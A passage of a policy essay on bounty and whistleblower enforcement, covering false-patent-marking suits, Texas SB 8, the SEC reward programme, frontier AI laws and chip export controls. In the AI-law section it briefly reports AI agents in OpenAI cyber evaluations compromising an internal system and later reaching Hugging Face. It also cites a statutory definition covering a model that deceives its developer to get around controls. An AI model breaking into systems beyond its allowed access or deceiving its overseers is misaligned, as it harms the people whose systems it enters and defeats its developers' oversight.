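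The court relied mainly on the wording of the statute, but it also reasoned that nobody would pay for patent litigation in order to split $500 with the government. Forest warned that fines for each article would create "a new cottage industry" of suits by people who had suffered no harm, and the Federal Circuit answered that the statute allowed such suits. To prevent absurd totals, it left judges free to set the fine for a cheap, mass-produced article at a fraction of a penny. When the case went back to the trial judge, she fined Forest $180, the highest price it had charged, for each of 38 articles, or $6,840 in total.

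### Twenty-one billion lids

Matthew Pequignot, a patent attorney, sued the Solo Cup Company in 2007 over expired patent numbers on the plastic lids of its disposable cups. *Pequignot v. Solo Cup Company* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, explains that Solo engraved the numbers in its moulds in the 1970s and 1980s, when it held valid patents. One patent expired in 1988 and the other in 2003, but the moulds, which can last 15 to 20 years, kept stamping the old numbers on the lids.

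Solo learned of the first expiry in 2000. Its outside lawyer advised it to remove the number if possible. The company decided to leave the number off new moulds but keep using the old ones until they wore out. Solo estimated that replacing the engraved parts all at once would have cost more than $500,000, not counting labour and lost production. Nobody asked the company whether a patent still covered its lids until Pequignot telephoned during the lawsuit, and he hung up before the operator could transfer him.

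He accused Solo of falsely marking about 21.76 billion lids. At the maximum fine that comes to

21.76 billion × $500 ≈ $10.9 trillion.

Orrick's *Federal Circuit Decides Important False Patent Marking Issue* (2010) notes that the government would have taken half of the fine. Courthouse News Service quotes Judge Alan Lourie as saying that this half would repay 42 percent of the national debt. The trial judge had counted each decision as one offence, which made the maximum fine $1,500, according to Morgan Lewis. The last two rows of the table apply the smaller fines that *Forest Group* allowed.

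| What counts as an offence | Fine for each | Total | Pequignot's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decision to mark | $500 | $1,500 | $750 |
| Each lid | $500 | $10.9 trillion | $5.4 trillion |
| Each lid | 1 cent | $218 million | $109 million |
| Each lid | 0.01 cent | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |

The statute gave a judge no method for choosing among the last three rows. Pequignot produced a chart showing that 1,094 of the moulds' cavities still carried an expired patent number, though Solo disputed this. Each cavity made a lid every four to six seconds. If all of them ran at once, the maximum fine for one cycle would be $547,000, more than Solo's estimate of the cost of replacing every engraved part. Even at a hundredth of a cent per lid, the total fine would have been about four times that estimate.

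Solo won because liability required an intent to deceive. Judge Leonie Brinkema held that a company that knowingly uses a false mark is presumed to intend deception but can rebut the presumption. She considered the presumption weaker for an expired patent, because anyone with a basic knowledge of patents can look up the expiry date. Solo rebutted it with evidence that it had followed its lawyers' advice and wanted to save money. The Federal Circuit upheld her decision in June 2010. As Finnegan's *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* (2010) explains, the court agreed that knowing a mark is false does not by itself prove an intent to deceive. By then, Solo had paid for about three years of litigation.

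### Bow ties and an injury to the government

Raymond Stauffer, another patent attorney, bought Brooks Brothers bow ties with a fastening mechanism marked with the numbers of patents that had expired in 1954 and 1955. He sued for the fines in 2008. The trial judge dismissed the case for lack of standing. A relator can rely on the government's injury, as the Supreme Court had held in *Stevens*, but the judge saw no evidence that the expired markings had injured the United States. Stauffer claimed that they had suppressed competition and harmed the economy, but the judge found this too speculative.

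In *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers, Inc.* (2010), the Federal Circuit reversed that decision. The court reasoned that Congress, by passing the statute, had defined false marking as an injury to the United States, so every violation injures the government, which always has standing to enforce its own laws. Congress had assigned part of the government's claim to "any person", so Stauffer had standing too. He did not have to show that the bow ties had misled anybody.

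On this reasoning, a relator can sue over a sovereign injury, which is the breach of the law itself. Brooks Brothers argued that a relator needs more, such as a loss to the Treasury. The Federal Circuit responded by citing statutes from the first American Congress that let informers sue people who failed to file a census return or traded with Indian tribes without a licence. Those offences had not directly cost the Treasury anything. The Supreme Court had relied on the same statutes in *Stevens*, so the Federal Circuit considered the question decided.

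Ciba Vision, a contact lens maker that was not a party to the case, objected that the false-marking law left the President too little control. Section 292 itself gave the government none of the powers over a relator's suit that the False Claims Act gives it. The court thought the objection relevant but declined to decide it because neither party had raised it. The court did let the government intervene on the relator's side.

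### The suits and what they earned

Zeuli, Bell and Muirhead (2015), in *A Marked Improvement*, count 45 false-marking cases between 2000 and the *Forest Group* decision, and 674 in the year after it. Defendants were easy to find because a lawyer could read the patent number on a product in a shop, check the patent's date online and file a complaint without an informant inside the company.

The relators earned much less than the theoretical maximum. Farella Braun & Martel's *Exposure And Settlement Value In False Marking Claims* reports, using Justice Department figures, that the government received $1,703,237 from settlements between May and 9 November 2010. The government took half of every settlement, so defendants had paid about $3.4 million in total, which equals the maximum fine on some 6,800 cup lids.

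The figure covers only about six months and leaves out legal fees, which may well have been the larger cost. If each of the 674 suits cost its defendants just $10,000 in legal fees, the total would be $6.7 million. A company with a good defence might still settle, because the cost of settling was known and low, while the fine for each article was unpredictable.

The suits had some benefits. Solo had also printed on its packaging that a product "may be covered" by patents, even on products that had none, and it removed the phrase during the case. The suits also gave other companies a strong reason to check their own marks. The Federal Circuit was right that a false mark can discourage competitors and researchers, and those who stay out of a market because of one are good examples of missing plaintiffs. But the number of a patent that expired in 1955 would mislead very few of them. The bounty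 was the same for finding an expired patent as for exposing one that had never covered the product, and expired patents were easier to find.

A public prosecutor would probably have ignored the bow ties, but relators had no reason to. Economists had long predicted that private enforcers would bring too many cases when the fine is high.

### Congress takes the bounty back

In February 2011 a federal judge in Ohio accepted an argument like Ciba's and held the false-marking bounty unconstitutional, in *Unique Product Solutions v. Hy-Grade Valve*. Congress passed the *Leahy-Smith America Invents Act* (2011) before an appeals court could settle the question. Since the act took effect on 16 September that year, only the government can sue for the fine. A private person can sue only for compensation, and only after suffering a competitive injury. Marking a product with an expired patent that once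 covered it is no longer an offence.

Congress applied these changes to pending cases, so relators who had already paid to bring suits lost them. Kenneth Brooks, who was suing over the patent number on a guitar string winder, argued that this violated his right to due process. National Law Review reports that the Federal Circuit rejected his argument in December 2012. A bounty hunter therefore takes the risk that the legislature will change the law before a judgment.

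The requirement of competitive injury made private suits depend again on an injured party, who may have trouble detecting the harm and proving it. A small firm that abandons a product because of a false patent number may never learn that the number was false. If it does, it must prove what it would have earned from a product it never made. Congress could have dealt with most of the abuse, and weakened detection less, by keeping the bounty for marks that were false from the start and tying the fine to the product's sales.

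### Ten thousand dollars from a stranger

Texas Senate Bill 8 forbids doctors to perform an abortion after detecting cardiac activity in the embryo, which the statute calls a fetal heartbeat, except in a medical emergency. NAAG's *Supreme Court Report* (2021) puts the limit at roughly six weeks of pregnancy and notes that only private individuals may enforce the law. Anyone except a state or local official can sue the doctor or anybody who knowingly helps, but not the patient. Network for Public Health Law's *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* gives driving the patient to the clinic as an example of helping.

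A successful plaintiff receives at least $10,000 for each abortion, plus legal costs and an order to prevent further violations. The state takes no share. If several people sue over the same abortion, the defendant has to pay the sum only once. A plaintiff can wait up to four years to sue and can usually do so in the county where he lives. A defendant who wins cannot recover her legal fees under the Act. She also cannot defend herself by relying on a court decision that allowed the abortion at the time if a higher court later overruled it.

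At the time, the Supreme Court still recognised a constitutional right to abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, so a six-week ban was plainly vulnerable to challenge. Opponents of a state law usually bring a constitutional challenge before anyone enforces it. They cannot sue the state itself because of sovereign immunity, a government's protection against suits it has not agreed to. Since *Ex parte Young* (1908), they have been able to sue in federal court to stop the official who would enforce the law, but Texas had left them no obvious official to sue.

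The clinics sued several defendants, but in *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*, decided on 10 December 2021, the Supreme Court let the challenge continue only against state licensing officials, by eight votes to one (SCOTUSblog, *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*). The clinics could not sue state judges, court clerks, the attorney general or private parties (Willamette Law Online, *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson*, 2021). Judges and clerks handle cases without taking a side in them, and the attorney general had no power to enforce the ban. The one private defendant had sworn that he did not intend to sue the clinics, so they could not show that he threatened them.

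Chief Justice Roberts and three colleagues would have also allowed suits against the attorney general and a court clerk. According to the Federalist Society, Roberts wrote that the law had the purpose and effect of nullifying the Court's rulings. The Congressional Research Service's *Texas Heartbeat Act (S.B. 8) Litigation* (2021) called the remaining option, suing licensing officials, a "narrow path". The Texas Supreme Court closed it in March 2022 when it decided that those officials had no authority to enforce the ban either.

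Once somebody sued, a defendant could still argue that the law was unconstitutional, as its supporters could point out. But that required a doctor willing to perform a forbidden abortion and risk losing the case.

### Clinics stopped before anyone sued

Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin's Texas Policy Evaluation Project counted 2,164 abortions at Texas clinics in September 2021, the first month of the law, against 4,313 in September 2020. This 50 percent fall overstates the change for Texas residents, because many went elsewhere. They also found that nearly 1,400 residents a month were travelling to clinics in nearby states by the end of the year. Aiken and colleagues (2022) found that requests from Texas to Aid Access, a service that posts abortion pills, rose from about 11 a day to 138 a day in the first week of the law, then settled at about 30 a day.

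Researchers disagree about how far the total fell once those alternatives are included. *The New York Times* combined the figures in March 2022 and estimated a fall of about 10 percent, although some people who order pills never take them. Bell, Stuart and Gemmill (2023) compared births in Texas with a weighted combination of other states and estimated 9,799 additional births between April and December 2022. That is about 1,090 a month, or about a quarter of the number of abortions at Texas clinics in September 2020. This estimate may be too high because other things also affected births, including the pandemic. The fall at clinics inside Texas is much better established, and it happened before any court had ordered anyone to pay.

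A simple calculation explains why clinics complied. If a clinic charged $600 for an abortion, it would lose money on each one after six weeks as soon as the chance of paying $10,000 exceeded

$600 / $10,000 = 6 percent.

The true threshold was lower, because the clinic also had its own costs and might have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers. Because any employee, neighbour or stranger could sue, few clinics could be confident that the risk was below 6 percent.

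A federal judge blocked the law on 6 October 2021, and an appeals court restored it two days later. Most clinics did not resume later abortions in the meantime because the statute let people sue afterwards over anything done while such an order was in force.

Alan Braid, a doctor in San Antonio, broke the law and announced it in *The Washington Post* in September 2021. Three suits followed. One plaintiff was a disbarred lawyer in Arkansas who said he wanted the money. Another, Felipe Gomez of Chicago, opposed the law and asked the court to strike it down. In December 2022 Judge Aaron Haas of Bexar County dismissed Gomez's suit because Gomez had no connection with the abortion and it had not harmed him. The Texas Constitution has its own standing requirement, and in Haas's view the legislature could not remove it by offering a reward. Another Texas judge, David Peeples, had reached a similar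 conclusion a year earlier. Neither trial court's ruling binds other judges or repeals the law.

Opponents of abortion also used the law to seek information. In early 2022, two Texas women asked courts for permission to question the leaders of abortion funds under oath before deciding whether to sue.

Only a short period shows the effect of the bounty by itself. The Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, and that August a Texas law made performing nearly any abortion a serious crime. Since then, nobody can tell how much of the change in clinics' behaviour comes from the threat of private suits.

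### Later laws of the same design

Justice Sotomayor had warned that the Court's decision "effectively invites" other states to copy Texas. California did so in 2022 with a law that lets private people sue sellers of certain illegal firearms for at least $10,000 per weapon. California's governor openly presented the law as a response to Texas.

Texas used the design again in House Bill 7, which took effect in December 2025. It lets private people seek at least $100,000 from those who make abortion pills or send them into the state. That is ten times the earlier sum, but a plaintiff unrelated to the pregnancy keeps only a tenth and must give the rest to charity, so the reward stays at about $10,000. Under the patent law and the False Claims Act, the plaintiff also receives less than the defendant pays, because part of the money goes to the government. A legislature worried about opportunistic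 plaintiffs can reduce their share without reducing the deterrent.

### Why one bounty filled the courts and the other did not

The number of suits is a poor measure of a bounty's effect. A bounty on future conduct gives people a reason to comply, but a sudden increase in the reward for past conduct mainly encourages lawyers to look for violations. The clinics had several months' warning before Senate Bill 8 took effect, knew what it prohibited and could avoid liability by stopping. *Forest Group*, however, multiplied the possible fine for articles that companies had already sold. Solo could change its moulds but could not recall the billions of lids already thrown away, and relators could sue over conduct from the previous five years.

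Ease of detection mattered less than one might expect. Texas clinics largely stopped performing prohibited abortions, even though medical records are private and violations were harder to detect than an old patent number on a cup lid. The clinics were responding to the size of the threat and the number of people who might sue. Companies with old patent numbers on their products mostly hadn't noticed that they could be sued.

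Neither law tied the payment to the harm done. Section 292 allowed the same $500 for a cup lid as for an industrial machine. Senate Bill 8 set a fixed minimum because legislators wanted to stop the conduct altogether, which only requires a sum large enough to deter it. A payment that is far too high could do damage when society wants an activity to continue with more care. It could close a chemical plant, for example, instead of getting a faulty valve repaired.

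### Whether a government can assign a claim when its only injury is a broken law

*Stauffer* is the clearest ruling that a government can assign its sovereign interest to a private person. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed that view in *United States ex rel. Bunk v. Gosselin World Wide Moving* (2013), in which a relator under the False Claims Act sought penalties without claiming that the government had lost money. The Chamber argued in its brief that a sovereign interest is simply the interest everyone has in seeing the law obeyed, which a government cannot hand to one person. The federal appeals court in Virginia let the relator sue and ordered a judgment of $24 million for 9,136 false invoices.

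*Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021) points the other way. California lets an employee sue for the penalties that an employer owes the state for breaking labour law, with part of the money going to the affected workers. Roderick Magadia, a former Walmart employee, sued over several breaches, including how the company calculated payments for missed meal breaks, though that calculation had not cost him anything. California's highest court describes these suits as a type of qui tam suit, but the federal appeals court for the western states held that Magadia had no standing on the meal-break claim and sent it back to a state court.

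The court gave two main reasons. The California law shares the penalty among all the affected employees, so it serves their interests as well as the state's. It also hands over the state's claim completely, and the state can't step in later, whereas the federal government keeps control of a relator's suit under the False Claims Act. The decision makes the government's continuing control part of the test for standing, which *Stauffer* did not, but it doesn't rule out every assignment of a purely sovereign injury. Section 292 gave the government less control than the False Claims Act does, so a court that followed *Magadia* might well have dismissed the case about the bow ties.

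*Stauffer* has the better historical argument, because the informers of the 1790s sued over offences that had cost the Treasury nothing. Plaintiffs under Senate Bill 8 could not easily use that argument in federal court. Texas forbids its officials to enforce the ban and takes none of the money, so it is hard to identify a claim that the state held and transferred to them. The federal standing rule does not apply in state courts, where whether an unharmed person can sue depends on each state's constitution.

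The dispute matters most for risks that have not yet caused harm. Suppose Congress fined chemical companies $50,000 for each day they ran a plant with a valve they knew to be faulty, and offered half the fine to anyone who sued and proved it. There has been no explosion, and the Treasury has lost nothing. Under the reasoning in *Stauffer*, an engineer at the plant would have standing from the first day, but on the Chamber's view only the government could sue. Even if *Stauffer* is right about standing, opponents could still argue, as Ciba did, that Congress had given away the President's power to enforce the law. A statute that let the government take over or end the engineer's suit would be easier to defend on both points.

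## Rewards for insiders: the SEC programme and frontier AI laws

A government can avoid the argument over who may sue by paying for information and bringing the case itself. The informant is not a party to the case, so no court has to decide whether she has standing or whether Congress has given away the President's power to enforce the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on shares and other investments, runs the best-known American programme of this kind.

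Such a programme can also deal with harm that has not happened. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) describes how the brokerage Merrill Lynch used accounting tricks after the 2008 financial crisis to withdraw billions of dollars of customer funds for its own trading. If Merrill had failed during those years, its reserve account could not have covered its customers' claims. It didn't fail, so the customers had no such loss to sue over, much like the neighbours of the chemical plant with the faulty valve. But Merrill had broken a rule, and insiders told the SEC. In 2016 Merrill admitted wrongdoing and paid $415 million. Two years later the SEC awarded three anonymous whistleblowers $83 million, a fifth of that sum.

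### From a tip to an award

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. A whistleblower must give the SEC original information voluntarily, which means before investigators ask for it. If the information leads to a successful case with penalties and repayments totalling more than $1 million, the whistleblower can apply for an award. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the awards in a case must together be 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. They come from a fund financed by violators' payments.

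The SEC normally awards the full 30 percent if that comes to no more than $5 million. Otherwise it considers how important the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It can also pay less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it, so an insider who lets a fraud grow risks losing money. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced awards four times for taking part and eight times for delay.

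Unlike a relator, an SEC whistleblower cannot pursue the case alone if the agency ignores her tip. She also receives nothing if the wrongdoer doesn't pay. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who had explained complicated transactions and saved its staff considerable time, but it paid nothing because it hadn't collected any money.

In the year to 30 September 2026, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. The table combines figures from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*, Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026) and Wang's *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (2026).

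| Fiscal year | Tips | People given awards | Total awards | Average award | SEC enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,000 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million | 784 |
| 2024 | 24,000 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million | 583 |
| 2025 | 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million | 456 |
| 2026 | 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million | 348 |

The averages give a poor idea of what a typical whistleblower receives. By August 2026, three people had received almost 90 percent of the year's award money, while 14 others had received less than $500,000 each, according to Wang.

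Awards may fall again, because they depend on how much the SEC collects. It brought fewer cases in 2026 than in any year for more than three decades. It obtained orders for about $860 million, excluding sums that defendants had already paid in other proceedings. Even if whistleblowers had prompted every case and every defendant paid in full, awards at 30 percent could not exceed $258 million.

### Whether money brings insiders forward

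The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the finance professors Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales. They identified who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC, which did not yet have its reward programme.

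They then compared health care, where the False Claims Act often offers a reward, with other industries. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. For example, a false bill may be easier for a nurse to recognise than a false valuation is for a bank clerk.

In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies whose employees first became eligible for rewards through the SEC programme with companies whose employees could already seek them under state laws. They estimated that the programme made accounting fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely at the first group. This is better evidence of deterrence than a count of tips, but researchers can only observe the frauds that somebody eventually finds. Grunewald, who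 favours rewards, still considers the programme's effect on lawbreaking understudied.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied what would persuade people at AI companies to report violations. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 1978 to 2020, and recorded 58 facts about each. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, while 27 percent had a financial one. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43 to 57 percent. These figures are ranges because the facts were unclear in some cases.

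Only four of the 30 had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the low figure for financial motives doesn't show that rewards are unimportant. The study also can't show how many more people a reward would have brought forward. Its sample consists of well-known people who spoke up and eventually succeeded, and it leaves out colleagues who knew the same facts and kept quiet, the people a reward is supposed to persuade. The figures on retaliation are more useful for setting the size of a reward, since they suggest that an insider who speaks up runs a serious risk of losing her job or prospects.

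A reward might also put off people who would have reported out of conscience. Beri and Baker cite a review that found conflicting experimental evidence but concluded that rewards increase reporting overall. They also cite interviews in which 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who had sued under the False Claims Act named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, although they stood to receive a share of any money recovered. Half reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia, so a reward may also compensate people who would have acted anyway.

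### False tips, trade secrets and trust

Rewards attract worthless tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025, and the same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. AI may make this worse. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers attribute a surge of tips to AI, though they expect some of those tips to lead to "compelling" cases.

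A false tip does a company little harm if the agency throws it away. It does more damage if it leads to a penalty, because companies that expect fines whether or not they comply have less reason to comply. The SEC requires whistleblowers to swear that their information is truthful, and it can permanently bar anyone who files three frivolous claims for awards. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. The stronger objection is the staff time needed to sort tips. Beri and Baker cite critics who put the SEC's sorting team at 30 to 50 people. If it was still that size in 2025, each member had between 300 and 500 tips to read, excluding those from the two prolific senders.

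Larger rewards do not seem to attract mostly bad cases. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives increased the number of whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act, the share that the government joined and the share that ended in settlements. If most of the additional whistleblowers had been opportunists, both shares should have fallen. But filing such a suit requires a lawyer and a detailed complaint, while anybody can send the SEC a tip in a few minutes, so the result may not fully apply to the SEC programme.

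Trade secrets are a particular worry for AI developers, whose models and training methods may be worth billions. A tip to an agency reveals much less than a leak to a newspaper. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who give a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But an agency that held evidence from several AI developers would be an attractive target for spies. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity for a whistleblower office, though mainly to protect the identity of its informants.

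Managers may also fear that staff will take problems to the government without raising them inside the company. The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower reported internally first, and a whistleblower can still be paid if the company then reports itself. Half of the people in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report internally, and by the last report at least 83 percent had reported outside the company. On that evidence, employees often turn to outsiders after the company has failed to act. But the law sometimes gives employees a reason to go outside first. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation does not cover an employee who has reported only to the company.

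The effect on trust between colleagues is harder to judge. AI researchers work in a small field, and a team may share less with someone who could earn millions from its mistakes. Fear of losing social standing was already a deterrent for at least 47 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied. Beri and Baker also warn that a very generous programme could give companies an excuse to resist outside audits.

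### What the frontier AI laws punish

A reward programme for AI insiders would need legal duties that companies could violate. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop frontier models, the most capable general AI systems. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must follow it.

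A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a critical safety incident or does not follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Only California's attorney general can sue over a violation. An employee can sue only if the developer retaliates against her.

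Insiders would be especially useful for enforcing the duty to follow the framework, because outsiders can read what a company promised to test but usually can't see whether it ran the test. However, the company writes the framework itself, and if it promises little, there are few commitments it can violate.

The incident rules are also narrow. A developer generally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The rules might not cover a break-in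 like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The state's attorney general can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Act does not give people harmed by an AI system any new right to sue.

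The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violations including breaching their duties under the Act, refusing to hand over documents and denying the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents without undue delay. People can complain to the authorities but cannot use the Act to claim damages. The EU protects people who report violations from retaliation but does not pay them.

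### Federal bills and pre-emption

The state laws may not last, because Congress can pre-empt them (override them with federal law), though it had not done so by the start of December 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

The main proposal began as the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026 by Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan. For three years, it would have pre-empted state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, federal law would supersede the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois (Senate Bill 315).

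The authors then split the draft into separate bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the Act to pre-empt only less strict state laws and to require more incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

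Other bills would do less for a reward programme. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A company that didn't report an incident to it would break no rule and owe no fine. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which would help in cases that already have an injured party.

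### Thirty percent of a million dollars

The table shows the largest award possible under each law if a legislature added a reward at the SEC's top rate. The European example assumes a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | 30 percent award |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
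| New York's RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| EU AI Act | €600 million | €180 million |

A single violation of SB 53 would not qualify under the SEC's rules, which require more than $1 million in sanctions, but several violations in one case could. As with false patent marks, the total depends on what a court counts as a separate violation. A developer that skipped the same promised test on ten models might owe $1 million or $10 million.

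An AI researcher may have far more than $300,000 to lose. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A 30 percent award would match those shares only if the penalty reached $6.7 million, which would take seven violations at the maximum penalty. At the extreme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which an award could match only if the penalty reached $333 million.

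Even these figures assume that the award is certain. Let F be the penalty, p the chance that a tip leads to an award, L what the insider would lose through retaliation and r the chance of losing it. Someone who cared only about money would report if

p × 0.3 × F > r × L.

Suppose she has $2 million to lose and a 50 percent chance of losing it, roughly the rate of career harm in Beri and Baker's sample. If she has a one-in-four chance of an award, the penalty would have to exceed $13.3 million. That estimate of her chances may be too high. The SEC gave one award for every 400 tips it received in fiscal 2026, although an insider with documents should have a much better chance than the average tipster.

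A legislature that wants to attract well-paid insiders with a share of the fine has to raise the fine, because raising the percentage would not be enough. Beri and Baker suggest that AI whistleblowers might need more than 30 percent, but point out that a reward must stay below the fine. Otherwise an employee and her company could arrange a violation, pay the fine, collect the reward and share the difference. If fines are capped at $1 million, the reward for exposing one violation must therefore stay below $1 million, about half of what Kokotajlo stood to lose.

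Most whistleblowers seem to care about more than money, so a smaller award could still persuade someone who already wanted to report. It could pay for a lawyer and cover several months without a salary. But $300,000 would not compensate a senior researcher for losing her career.

### A reward for reporting smuggled chips

Export control violations carry much larger penalties. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved large numbers there. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports. Like the SEC programme, it would leave enforcement to an agency, in this case the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

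The bureau can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction. For a $100 million shipment, the maximum penalty would be $200 million and the award $20 million to $60 million. Grunewald estimates that an insider could have earned more than $150 million by reporting early that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC was making chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Instead, an independent research firm discovered this by examining a Huawei chip, after TSMC had shipped millions of them.

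The bureau also needs the help: when Grunewald wrote, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A warehouse worker in Malaysia may know which crates of servers left for China when neither the bureau nor the chipmaker does. The bill would use the penalties to pay for awards and for handling reports, so the bureau would not need extra money from Congress. But since 1996 its penalties have come to only about $13 million in a typical year, which would not support many investigators at the start.

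Grunewald doubts that rewards would encourage people to stage violations. If two conspirators staged one and paid a $10 million penalty, they would get back at most $3 million. An employee could profit by tricking her employer into a violation and leaving it to pay the penalty, but Grunewald knows of no such case in comparable programmes.

He is more worried about collecting the penalties. Many smugglers are small resellers abroad with no assets in the United States, and some could never pay a fine in proportion to the shipment. An informant who exposed one of these judgment-proof smugglers might receive nothing. The reward would work better against large server makers and distributors that do business in the United States.

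Another weakness of paying informants a share of penalties is that they get nothing when the government punishes a company without fining it. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, for suspected smuggling. According to *The New York Times*, whose reporting Lau and colleagues summarise, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025 after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on a list of companies that face export restrictions. Being listed may hurt a company more than a fine, but it raises no money to share with an informant.

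In November, lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. The proposals Lau and colleagues name would tighten the controls, but the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is not one of them.

### When the danger breaks no rule

Some of the most important warnings would be about lawful conduct. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

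The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would forbid companies to retaliate against employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law has long used this standard for government employees. SB 53 is narrower. An employee who reports a danger rather than a violation must have reason to believe that it arises from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

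Grassley's bill offers remedies for retaliation but no reward. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current proposals, but want it to state that taking back an employee's shares counts as retaliation. Otherwise, a court would have to decide whether the bill covers the kind of loss Kokotajlo faced. In September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

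The two bills differ because an agency can reward an insider with a share of a fine only if somebody has broken a rule. If a researcher warns that a lawful experiment might cause a disaster, the agency has no fine to share with her. The government could pay a fixed sum for such warnings from taxes, but officials would then have to decide how dangerous the experiment was and what the warning was worth, with even less evidence than a jury has after a near miss.

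The alternative is to make the dangerous conduct a violation. Suppose an employee had objected when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations in July 2026, soon after its agents compromised an internal system. Grassley's bill would have barred OpenAI from firing her for warning the government. If the law had also required developers to pause such tests until an outside inspector had checked the repairs, with a $100 million fine for restarting early, she could have qualified for an award of up to $30 million before the agents reached Hugging Face.

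## Fine-insured bounties: paying hunters in place of victims

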